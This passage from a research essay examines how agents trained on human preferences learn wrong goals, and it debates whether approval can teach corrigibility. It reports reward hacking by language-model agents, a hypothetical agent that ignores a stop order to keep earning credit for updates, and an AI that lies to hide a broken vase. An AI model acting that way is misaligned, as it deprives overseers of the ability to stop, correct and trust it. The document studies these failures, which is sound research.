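They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each from the data set described earlier, which mixes requests for help with provocations. Another team had already added two synthetic labels to each pair, one based on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. The simulated rater's objective matched the type of prompt in 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of comparisons, depending on the set. At 50%, the objective and the prompt type were unrelated.

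Three reward models learned from each set, all using the same fixed numerical representation of the text:

- The base model received the rater's objective as an extra input.
- The multihead model formed a shared summary of the text and passed it to a separate scorer for each objective.
- The adversarial model added a network that tried to guess the objective from the shared summary. Training changed the summary to make the guess fail, in order to remove clues about the type of prompt while keeping whatever affects the preference.

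The table shows their accuracy on new comparisons where the objective did *not* match the prompt type, for four of the six settings.

| Matched comparisons in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model helped most when the link was strong but not complete. With 90% matched comparisons, it did about as well as the base model did with 70%, so it helped about as much as tripling the share of mismatched examples. With no mismatched examples, it was the worst of the three, so a better design can't replace them.

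Testing only on data like the training data would have made the most confounded data set look best. On *matched* comparisons, the base model's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.1% as the link went from absent to complete, and the other two models also improved.

In the simulation, the reward models were given each rater's objective, but real users rarely state theirs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users for short reasons or inferring their objectives from earlier interactions. At a minimum, the suspect list should note who set each task, who judged it and whether they were the same person.

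### Raters' habits and working conditions

Teams often describe raters by age, country and education, but Prolific found that these characteristics explained only about 1% of how people judged. Individual habits were more stable. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the criteria on the form pointed the same way. In 41%, some criteria decided the choice and the rest were ties, and in 17%, at least one criterion contradicted the final choice. Among 9,681 people who made two or more comparisons, the same detailed pattern recurred 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. These patterns come from the votes themselves, so they can't be used to identify a rater's habits in advance, but they are a good reason to keep an anonymous identifier for each rater rather than just a demographic group.

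Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a less familiar suspect, the distress that annotation work may cause. Workers might bring it with them from content moderation, or distressing prompts within the preference task might produce it. The hypothesis is that strained raters come to favour answers that acknowledge emotion at once, validate it without conditions, mirror the user's feelings and delay any advice. The proposal makes five predictions:

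1. Raters' preference for unconditional validation increases with their cumulative exposure to distressing content.
2. Trained models show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions.
3. Models trained with different groups of raters, working under different conditions, diverge most on emotional prompts.
4. Affected models offer more validation, relative to redirection, when a user is in distress.
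5. On borderline prompts, such as those expressing suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards supportive engagement instead of a formulaic refusal.

Nobody has yet tested these predictions, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not preference ranking. Only the first prediction is about raters, and outsiders can't check it without a company's private records. The others are about finished models, and deliberately designing a model to be warm could produce much the same behaviour.

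A trainer with access to the labels can better test whether distress affects raters' choices. The hypothesis becomes more plausible if choices drift within a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and less plausible if they stay stable once the trainer allows for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. For now, rater distress belongs on the list as a possible bias that is easy to record.

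### What the rating form can add

The questions on a form can also change the answers. Hosking and colleagues compared quality scores from people who had first checked a text for specific errors with scores from people who had not. In almost every case, errors correlated more strongly with quality in the first group. The researchers attribute this to priming, in which checking for an error leads people to give it more weight in the overall score. But in that group the same people gave both ratings, so their general impression of the text could also have strengthened the correlation.

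There is good evidence for such general impressions. As an attention check, the researchers paired some requests with answers to other requests. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though neither depends on the request. In Prolific's data, a single underlying factor accounted for 65% of the variation across five ratings, including the overall choice. Adding "Did the agent keep you informed?" to a form may therefore give little more than another measure of how much the rater liked the run.

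### What people want from an agent's messages

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who were new to agents use Operator and Manus, two commercial agents that can control a computer. The participants used them to plan a holiday, make slides or budget a stipend. Some wanted only the final result, and one of them called the output "almost an overwhelming amount of information". Others wanted progress updates so that they could supervise the work and feel confident in it. Both groups found the logs hard to follow because dense, uniform text obscured important milestones.

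More messages would not necessarily have helped. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into an operational error, such as a website blocking the agent, and many didn't realise it because Operator generally froze without an error message. Like the user in the database example, they lacked one particular piece of information. Participants also tended to judge the agents generously even when tasks failed, so satisfaction may be a poor measure of how well an agent keeps people informed.

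Explanations raise a related problem. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their code, and half used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students did not know that they would later be asked about their own code. Those with the agent did better on the initial task but much worse on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

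The agent users recognised that they understood their code less well, but they still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. Even the chatbot users rated the agent higher for future tasks, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 2.7 for the chatbot. The agent had summarised its work and displayed each edit for review, but several students saw no need to read this information because they could preview the finished page. Raters comparing whole runs may similarly reward speed and ease over being well informed.

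Benchmark designers already assume that users' preferences vary. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) defines 31 preference settings, covering things like how often an agent asks for confirmation, how fast it proceeds and how much of its work it shows. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) includes a student who needs explanations and a senior engineer who wants a review without introductory tutorials. Both are useful checklists of preferences to look for in the data, but their users are simulated, so they are not evidence of what real people want.

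There is very little direct evidence about update frequency, mainly remarks from a few novices in one-hour sessions and the mixed comments from programmers described earlier. Neither Shome and colleagues nor Balepur and colleagues varied the number of updates while keeping their content the same. The running example's premise that raters like frequent updates is therefore an assumption for the company to test.

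### A suspect list for the database job

The hypothetical company's list might look like the table below. Some of the preferences in it have opposite effects. Liking a busy feed favours the run with more updates, while liking speed and ease favours the run with fewer. If both preferences are present, the number of updates could appear unrelated to approval overall, even though each preference affects many individual choices.

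| Suspect | How it could change the choice | What to record | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the user informed (the intended value) | The engineer can decide what happens to the 312 accounts | Whether the agent raised the mismatch before overwriting anything | Assumed in the example |
| Number of updates | A busy feed feels reassuring, or annoying | Number of messages, with routine ones counted separately | A few novices' remarks, in both directions (Shome and colleagues) |
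| Length of messages | Long reports look thorough | Number of words in each record | Helped chat answers up to a point in 2023; slightly hurt them in 2026 |
| Confident tone | "Migration complete" discourages the engineer from checking | Tone, and whether each claim is true | Large effect on how many errors crowdworkers report in chat answers (Hosking and colleagues) |
| Agreement with the engineer | An agent that accepts a risky plan is pleasant to work with | Whether the plan had a flaw and whether the agent objected | Small effect in chat votes (Prolific) |
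| Speed and ease | A quick run with little to read feels better | Running time, and answers to a short quiz on what changed | One study of 54 students (Balepur and colleagues) |
| Engineer's role | Engineers on live systems set risky jobs and also want more reassurance | Role, type of job, and who set and judged it | Simulated raters only (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar) |
| Recent outages | Anxious engineers all favour the chattier run | Dates of outages and the order of ratings within a session | Untested, by analogy with the proposal about distressed raters |
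| Rating screen | The message feed appears first, and file changes sit behind a link | Version of the screen, and what the rater opened | Indirect: general impressions affect separate ratings |

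## Experiments in which agents learned the wrong goal from preferences

A preference on the suspect list does harm only if the reward model or the agent learns it. To show that this has happened, an experimenter needs to know the true reward, which the company in the example doesn't know. Researchers have therefore mostly used simulated robots and simple games, where they write the true reward themselves, hide it during training and use it afterwards to measure the harm.

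### Robots trained on accurate labels

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Jeremy Tien and colleagues, was the first systematic study of this kind. Its three main tasks were simulated. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot carries pieces of food on a spoon to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a particular spot on a person's arm.

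The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time to produce recordings of varying skill. The largest training set contained all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 recordings. Instead of using human raters, the researchers labeled the recording with the higher true reward in each pair as preferred. They trained a small neural network to learn a reward from these labels, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

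In each cell with two numbers below, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for the policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Learned score | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

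In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, so the low success rates were not due to training failing to find high-scoring behaviour. The opposite happened in a fourth task, which used a running robot. With the largest data set, the learned reward gave 816 to the policy trained on the true reward and only 191 to the new policy, so the reward was roughly right and the policy training was at fault.

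In the Feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In nearly every successful recording, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network could use the spoon's signed position along one axis instead. The two measures agree while the spoon is in front of the face, but once it passes the mouth, the distance grows again while the signed measure keeps improving. The learned reward therefore favoured moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

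The held-out preferences came from the same kind of recordings, so testing on them could not reveal this. Many were also easy. If the 60 test recordings were spread evenly over the six levels of randomness, about 85% of the test pairs compared recordings from two different levels.

More labeled pairs helped in one task, Feeding, where success rose from 6% to 44% to 60% as the number of pairs grew from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326. Success in Itch Scratching never rose much above 1%. In Reacher, accuracy rose from 93.9% with the smallest set of pairs to 96.6% with the largest, while the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

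### What made the robots' failures worse

Irrelevant inputs, or *distractor features*, did the most visible harm in Reacher. The true reward depends only on distance to the target and motor effort, but the reward model also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. In the recordings, faster movement correlated with slightly higher reward. The trained arm folded up and spun at speeds far beyond any in the training data, so even a small weight on speed added a lot to its predicted reward. An agent that can send any number of updates could exploit a small weight on updates in the same way.

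Performance in Reacher improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors the researchers removed. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, because the misused feature was the spoon's position, which the true reward depends on. Deleting updates from the reward model's input would have the same problem.

The researchers also simulated four kinds of imperfect rater: one who chooses probabilistically, one who gives less weight to the early part of a recording, one who skips pairs in which both recordings are poor, and one who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The probabilistic rater mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Held-out accuracy stayed high while the trained policies got much worse. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5%. As described earlier, reward models may keep most of their accuracy under random label noise, but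 Tien and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to how much the noise has harmed the policy.

Missing information led to even worse results. When the reward model in Feeding could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food either, so the failure came from the learned reward model. With full information, the comparison run succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 60% in the main experiment, which suggests that results in this task are sensitive to the set-up. The direction of the effect agrees with the earlier calculation for poorly measured informedness.

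Several plausible remedies failed:

- Larger reward models helped steadily only in Feeding with the largest data set. In one comparison, a larger model matched the true reward more closely on the training recordings and less closely on the behaviour that training produced.
- A penalty for straying from the training recordings made matters worse, apparently because the agent could exploit errors in the penalty as well.
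- Fifty rounds of new comparisons, each with ten recordings of the current policy, left performance poor. The researchers call this test preliminary.

In Itch Scratching, it did help to add an input stating whether the robot had just made a proper scratch. The reward model already received the positions and forces needed to work this out, but had not learned to combine them. For the database job, the equivalent would be a field recording whether the agent raised the mismatch before overwriting anything.

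### Reward confusion in a fixed archive

Companies' archives often contain mostly decent work and little that is very poor. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) imitated this by limiting low-scoring recordings to a tenth of the data. "Offline" in the title means that the reward model learns from a fixed collection of recordings before the agent starts training.

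The Confusing Minigrid benchmark has six small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. The water settles when an agent reaches the goal and stays there, so calm water predicts success, but the agent could also calm the water by standing still anywhere. The three worlds are an empty room, a room with random obstacles and a room with a strip of lava to cross.

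In the other three, the correlate is a place or a colour. During training, the goal beyond the lava is usually in the same spot in one, the correct door is in the upper wall in another, and the key to fetch is yellow in the third. Each arrangement holds in 90% of training environments, and the tests vary it.

The proposed remedy, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of recordings. It picks the recording whose rank should most reduce uncertainty about the reward model's weights, then asks the rater for enough comparisons to place it. If A beats B and B beats C, it adds the label "A beats C" without asking. The table gives average true return over five runs, with standard deviations. Both methods used the same total number of labels: 600 for the door task and the lava task with a moving goal, and 300 for the rest.

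| Task | Ordinary preference learning | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Random obstacles | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava, moving goal | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

Five runs per method and the reported p-values provide only weak evidence for the remedy. In another test with 25 runs per method, 6 runs failed with the ordinary method and 2 failed with IMPEC (p = 0.08). IMPEC may be fragile with real raters because one wrong answer can misplace a recording and produce several wrong labels. Chen and colleagues kept label noise low and list this as a limitation.

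The results of ordinary learning varied widely because some runs learned the correlate and failed, while others on the same task learned the right reward. When several rewards fit the labels almost equally well, which one the network finds can depend on chance. Because the correlation here was imperfect, extra data eventually fixed the problem. Ordinary learning still failed sometimes with 900 labels, but with 1,500 it was about as consistent as IMPEC with 300.

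### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

In both of those studies the learned score was wrong. An agent can also learn to pursue something that only correlates with the intended goal when the score is right on every training example. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns ten points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

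Simple success rates can hide the fact that an agent has learned the wrong goal. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, but a script that only moved or jumped right got it in 55.5%.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. But the amount of variety needed depends on the case. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

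Another of their games is more like the case of the updates, because its correlate is a means to the goal. The agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. An agent trained where every update was useful might similarly keep producing updates after they stopped being useful.

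The failure also occurs without reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which a computer asks a user for the values of two unknowns in an expression and then evaluates it. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking the user at least one question, and so was every example.

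### Telling the two failures apart

In a hypothetical case of reward misidentification, a company's reward model gives too much weight to status updates, and the agent sends sixty per job because each one adds to its score.

Now suppose the reward model is correct and gives credit only for what the user learns in time to act, but in every training job the software being run happens to log each problem. An agent that forwards the latest log line after every step tells the user everything important and earns full credit. In the database job, the 312 accounts don't appear in the log, so the agent would have to compare the two databases itself. It forwards sixty log lines and overwrites the accounts. This is goal misgeneralisation if the agent was capable of making the comparison.

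During training the two agents look alike. Both send many messages and score highly, and both reward models predict the raters' choices well. To tell the agents apart, the company needs a job in which an agent can send frequent messages without giving useful information, and it needs the reward model's scores as well as the agent's behaviour. It can use the reward model to score the agent's own record of the database job alongside a record with three messages, one of which gives the warning. Langosco and colleagues note that bad behaviour scores highly when the reward is misspecified, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it.

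| Record with the higher score | Can the agent compare the databases when asked? | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty messages, no warning | Yes or no | Reward misidentification |
| Three messages, with the warning | Yes | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Three messages, with the warning | No | Lack of capability |

The remedy depends on whether the reward model is right. If it is, training on more varied jobs with the same reward model may be enough, as it was with the coins. If it is wrong, that extra training will reward more chatter.

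The table does not cover every case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both problems at once. Correcting the reward model would then leave the agent's habit in place until further training removed it. The test also fails under direct preference optimisation, because the implied reward is automatically high for behaviour the policy has come to favour.

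InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues first suggest goal misgeneralisation. If training contained few harmful requests, the goal "give an informative answer" would have fitted it well. But labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward itself was at fault. Without scores for such answers, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

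### Tests with language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) report the closest recent counterpart to the CoinRun experiment. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Every reward in training was correct, but Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of questions it answered with A rose from 26% to 94%.

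The models kept some of their maths skill but chose answers by position, which is the pattern that defines goal misgeneralisation. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out a difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, and then answered A. An AI judge found sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of this model's test answers. A stricter check, which looked for the right number at the end of the reasoning, put the figure at 19%.

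Larger Qwen models kept high accuracy under the same training. After 200 more training steps with shuffled answers, some models recovered, but two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of questions in a small test on other subjects. Mishra and colleagues deliberately used a crude correlate, and they rewarded correctness rather than human preference.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) examines a problem closer to a wrong reward. The researchers put language-model agents in text versions of small grid worlds, each with a visible reward for the agent and a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. In one world, a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow tile to collect reward instead of completing laps. When the researchers trained smaller models on the visible reward, that reward rose, but the hidden measure did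 not improve and sometimes fell.

Some of the untrained agents' failures may have occurred because the prompts didn't state the task. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9 to 22, still short of the maximum of roughly 45.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what nine language models learned from a user's preferences. The models saw the user's past choices, in which a value such as avoiding harm always came with a surface feature such as formal language. They then had to predict the user's choice between two new options, one with only the value and the other with only the feature. They predicted that the user would choose the value only 30% of the time. Forty examples worked no better than five, and telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate to 33%.

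Both explanations fitted the past choices perfectly, so following the surface feature was not strictly a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested models from 2024 and 2025 without training them further, so the result is better evidence of which explanation those models favoured than of what training on preferences would do to an agent. A bias towards the surface feature would still be a bad starting point for a reward model built on one of these models.

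Like the robots' accuracy, the accuracy of reward models that explain their verdicts in writing can be misleading. *R-Align* (2026) reports that one such model picked the right answer with an unsound justification 37% to 62% of the time, and another did so 20% to 40% of the time, depending on the benchmark. An AI judge decided which justifications were unsound, and a written justification may not be what produced the verdict.

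None of these experiments trains a language-model agent on preferences with a known correlate and then separates the preferences from the correlate. No one seems to have run that experiment yet, which would be the direct counterpart of Tien and colleagues' study.

### From simulated robots to software agents

The weakness of the accuracy test carries over most clearly to software jobs. Held-out job records have the same limitation if they come from the same source as the training records. The robots' learned reward went wrong even though the labels reflected no preference for the correlate itself, as in the earlier calculation with an indifferent rater.

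These failure rates do not carry over to software agents. Tien and colleagues trained a reward network with two small hidden layers on a few dozen numbers, whereas a reward model for software agents usually starts from a language model that already encodes much about databases and what users need. Such a model might rate sixty empty messages as useless. Training also usually keeps a language-model agent close to its starting behaviour, which is already competent, while the robots' training had no comparable constraint.

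Human labels make the problem harder in other ways. The synthetic rater had no role, mood or liking for a busy feed, so the experiments leave out hidden common causes and shared bias. The reward models in these experiments also reached accuracies above 90%, whereas those of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stayed below 70%. When a reward model makes that many errors, a trainer would find it harder to notice that some of them follow a correlate.

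Experiments with learned rewards in games offer some further support. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes work by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained Atari agents on rewards learned from preferences and demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward model rewarded the agent for being in promising positions, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. A reward model that gives credit for the update itself encourages the same behaviour.

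### How far behaviour shows a goal

The CoinRun experiment does not show that the agent "wants" to go right. Shah and colleagues deliberately define a goal minimally, as a task that the behaviour in a given setting can be viewed as carrying out well. This definition does not require the agent to have desires or the network to represent the goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a stronger definition, in which goals are represented inside the network, and behaviour alone cannot establish that such representations exist.

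Even under the thin definition of a goal, a CoinRun agent that runs right might be trying to move right or to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different correlates of reward, so no single goal describes both.

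An agent can also learn several goals and give them different weights. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents valued several features of their targets to different extents, and agents trained on more varied features pursued more goals. The database agent might likewise value informing its user, but less than it values sending messages.

A useful way to test whether a system has a goal or just a habit is to see whether its behaviour adapts when conditions change. Langosco and colleagues compared how well a path through a grid could be explained by an agent seeking some goal and by a fixed rule with no goal. They counted a policy as an agent if it still reached the old goal location from new starting points, but not if it got stuck. The company could test the database agent in a similar way by disabling its usual message tool. If the agent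 finds another way to post empty updates, assuming that its goal is to send updates is a good way to predict what it will do elsewhere. If the updates stop, it is better described as having a habit of posting after each step.

Good behaviour needs the same scrutiny, because an agent can behave safely by mistake. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, designed to test whether agents avoid being interrupted, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum on the hidden safety measure because it misidentified the interruption tile as an item to collect and walked into it.

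## Can approval teach an agent to stay open to correction?

Keeping users informed matters largely because it lets them step in. It is part of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let its overseers inspect it, correct it and shut it down. In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that corrigible agents work to "keep their human principal driving the situation", where the principal is the person the agent answers to.

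Paul Christiano (2017) argued in *Corrigibility* that if raters value corrigibility, training on their approval could produce it without any special method. Harms largely agrees with him about what corrigibility is but doubts that approval will teach it.

### The argument from short-term preferences

Christiano has in mind an *act-based* agent, which chooses each action according to what its overseer wants in the short term. In one version, the agent predicts how happy the overseer would say they were with each possible action and picks the best. The argument has three premises:

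1. People prefer, in the short term, that an agent be correctable.
2. An agent trained on their short-term preferences will respect that one too.
3. An agent that is approximately corrigible will tend to become more so.

When someone presses the off button, such an agent turns off because that person wants it to. Christiano thinks even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they want this, or that they don't want the agent to lie to them. Judging whether a plan would mislead someone is also easier than coming up with the deception, and the agent's predictions should improve as it becomes more capable.

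The third premise depends on what an agent does with imperfect knowledge. If the agent knows roughly what its overseer wants, it knows that the overseer would like it to understand better, so it will help with that. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", because an agent that starts close enough to what the overseer wants moves closer, like a marble rolling towards the bottom of a bowl.

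He says the argument mostly covers situations like those in training, and that it doesn't apply to an agent that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals. In that case, even a slight difference in values could turn the agent against its overseer.

Wei Dai, commenting on Evan Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), pointed out that people may not notice when they lose control, for instance when an AI system's argument changes their mind. Christiano has explained that by "short-term preferences" he means what people would want on reflection. A forum comment, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, compares this to the chess program AlphaZero, which rates one move best at first but may rate another best after a long search.

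Preference labels are closer to what a person favours at first glance than to what she would prefer on reflection. An engineer who skims two long records and picks one has not thought for long about whether she could have corrected the agent. So even if the first premise is true, the labels may contain little information about the preference it describes.

### When the task outweighs the stop order

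Harms objects that most of what people want from an agent at any moment has nothing to do with corrigibility. He writes that when he asks a robot for coffee, "I mostly want coffee". An agent that weighs all his preferences together will give up some corrigibility whenever doing so satisfies his other preferences enough. It might cure cancer instead of fetching the coffee, since he would prefer the cure. That agent would be dangerous if it misjudged what he preferred.

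Suppose an engineer orders the database agent to stop halfway through its job. The reward model deducts 3 points for ignoring a stop order and adds 2.5 for a finished migration. As before, forty updates are worth one point, and the agent has forty left to send. Ignoring the order therefore scores 2.5 + 1 − 3 = 0.5 points more than obeying it. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of ignoring the order by about 150. Without the credit for updates, obeying would score 0.5 points more, and the best policy would divide those odds by about 150.

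The agent then keeps working on a job the engineer has told it to abandon, and keeps sending her detailed updates. Rewarding updates has given it a reason to resist her order, because stopping the job would end the updates.

By Christiano's definitions, this reward model is wrong about the engineer's preferences. If she would rather the agent had stopped, an agent that followed her actual preferences would stop. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on the reward model being accurate in a rare situation. If few training jobs contain a stop order, the labels provide little evidence about how to weigh one against a finished migration. The answer also doesn't cover an engineer who would be glad that the agent carried on. An agent that ignored her order would satisfy her preferences without being corrigible.

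### A user who does not want to be informed

Christiano later gave another reason to expect a clear line between corrigible and incorrigible behaviour. In his example, an AI system breaks a vase while cleaning someone's house. It could admit this, clear up without saying anything, make a feeble attempt to hide the damage, or buy an identical vase and lie convincingly. The owner would rate each of the first three options lower than the one before, but would rate the last highest because nothing would seem wrong. Badly rated options therefore separate honest behaviour from thorough deception, both of which rate well.

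Harms considers an owner who prefers not to hear about breakages. Such an owner no longer rates silence badly, and Harms sees no natural boundary between acceptable discretion and a cover-up. In the database job, an engineer might say, "Don't message me until it's finished." An agent that set the 312 accounts aside and one that overwrote them would then both send nothing.

Christiano allowed for owners who want the system to save their attention, and he thought this preference would not change which behaviours count as corrigible. He is right if the agent remains open to inspection. The engineer can decline updates and still expect a working stop button, a readable log and a true answer when she asks about the accounts. But an agent trained only on her approval has no reason to provide these things unless they affect her ratings, and someone who wants no messages may never check for them.

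### Pursuing the signs of approval

Harms also expects early systems to fix on stand-ins for people's preferences, such as verbal approval or body language. In a 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, he imagines an AI system for which a thumbs-up was a good sign of success in training. After gaining far more power, it might keep pursuing thumbs-ups while people told it to stop, an example of goal misgeneralisation. A system with several stand-ins could score worse on some by refusing to shut down, but gain more than it lost on the others.

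Predicting people's reactions better might not make an agent more open to correction, because it can know that people object and still have no reason to care. Christiano's agent cares in the sense that it chooses its actions based on the reactions it predicts. The disagreement is therefore about what kind of agent results from training on approval, and arguments about how well agents understand people can't settle it.

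Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, offers a partial defence of Christiano's idea. An agent that seeks a good rating from its overseer after the fact could get one by deceiving or brainwashing the overseer, but if the agent evaluates each plan by what the overseer would think of it now, a plan to brainwash the overseer scores badly. Byrnes sees a parallel in human pride. People who admire an honest friend are unlikely to trick that friend into thinking them honest, because they can imagine what the friend would think of the trick.

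No person could review all of an agent's plans, so the agent needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and that substitute may come to differ from the real overseer. It also can't judge ideas that the overseer wouldn't understand. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether any of this leads to a safe design.

The company's training uses the weaker arrangement. Its engineers judge finished jobs from the records, so they may prefer a job because its record misleads them. If they judged plans beforehand, with the consequences spelled out, the training would come closer to what Christiano's argument requires.

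### Training for corrigibility alone

Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal, which he calls Corrigibility as Singular Target. The agent would have no separate goal of finishing jobs, pleasing people or preventing harm. If asked for coffee, it would check that it had understood the request and that nobody would get burned, then fetch the coffee because following instructions is part of being corrigible. In the database job, the agent would place no value on finishing the migration once the engineer had told it to stop, so no other goal would compete with her order.

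Training would start with a model that can already predict text or video and would reward it for matching examples of corrigible behaviour. Researchers would then introduce new situations slowly and correct failures as they appeared before making the model more capable. Harms expects corrigibility to be easier to teach than human values because it is a simpler concept. Corrigibility is also one of the few goals that give an agent no reason to resist changes to its goals.

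However, such an agent has no scruples of its own. According to Harms, if its principal told it to build a bioweapon, it should check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences and then obey. He thinks misuse is probably the proposal's greatest flaw. In the interview with Wiblin, he calls the plan "extremely dangerous" and says that slowing down AI development would be much wiser.

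### Labelling the appearance of corrigibility

People would still have to supply the examples, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that nobody understands corrigibility well enough to do this. Raters will approve of whatever looks corrigible to them, and a capable model will learn to predict their judgements, including the mistakes. The same people will miss these mistakes when they test the model, because the mistakes come from not knowing what to ask for. This problem doesn't arise with mathematical proofs, because people can check them almost without error.

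Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, concedes that the examples would contain errors even if several people checked each one. A model trained on them might learn a goal of explaining how corrigible it is, and so manipulate its overseers without intending to. (The database agent's constant updates are a cruder version of the same failure.) But he doesn't think this makes the project hopeless. A teacher can't see whether a student understands algebra, but can get evidence from harder questions, essays and tests taken without the teacher in the room.

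Wentworth answers that training can select for statements that sound like the results of honest self-examination, but not for the self-examination itself. He adds that people who measure something easy in place of something hard are usually wrong about how the two are related. Hubinger argued similarly in 2019 that overseers could verify a purely behavioural property only by testing every input, so they would need to understand how corrigibility works inside the model.

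Earlier evidence supports part of each position. The crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the texts that had the most, which is the kind of mistake Wentworth expects. More careful checks did find those errors, but nobody has a comparable check for corrigibility.

Harms and Wentworth agree that the strategy would probably fail, but disagree about whether anyone can be sure of that in advance. Thinking aloud, Harms puts the risk of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in capability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about the concept. The chance of success is about 11% (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3) if these risks are independent, but could be as high as 30% if they tend to occur together.

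### Does a near miss correct itself?

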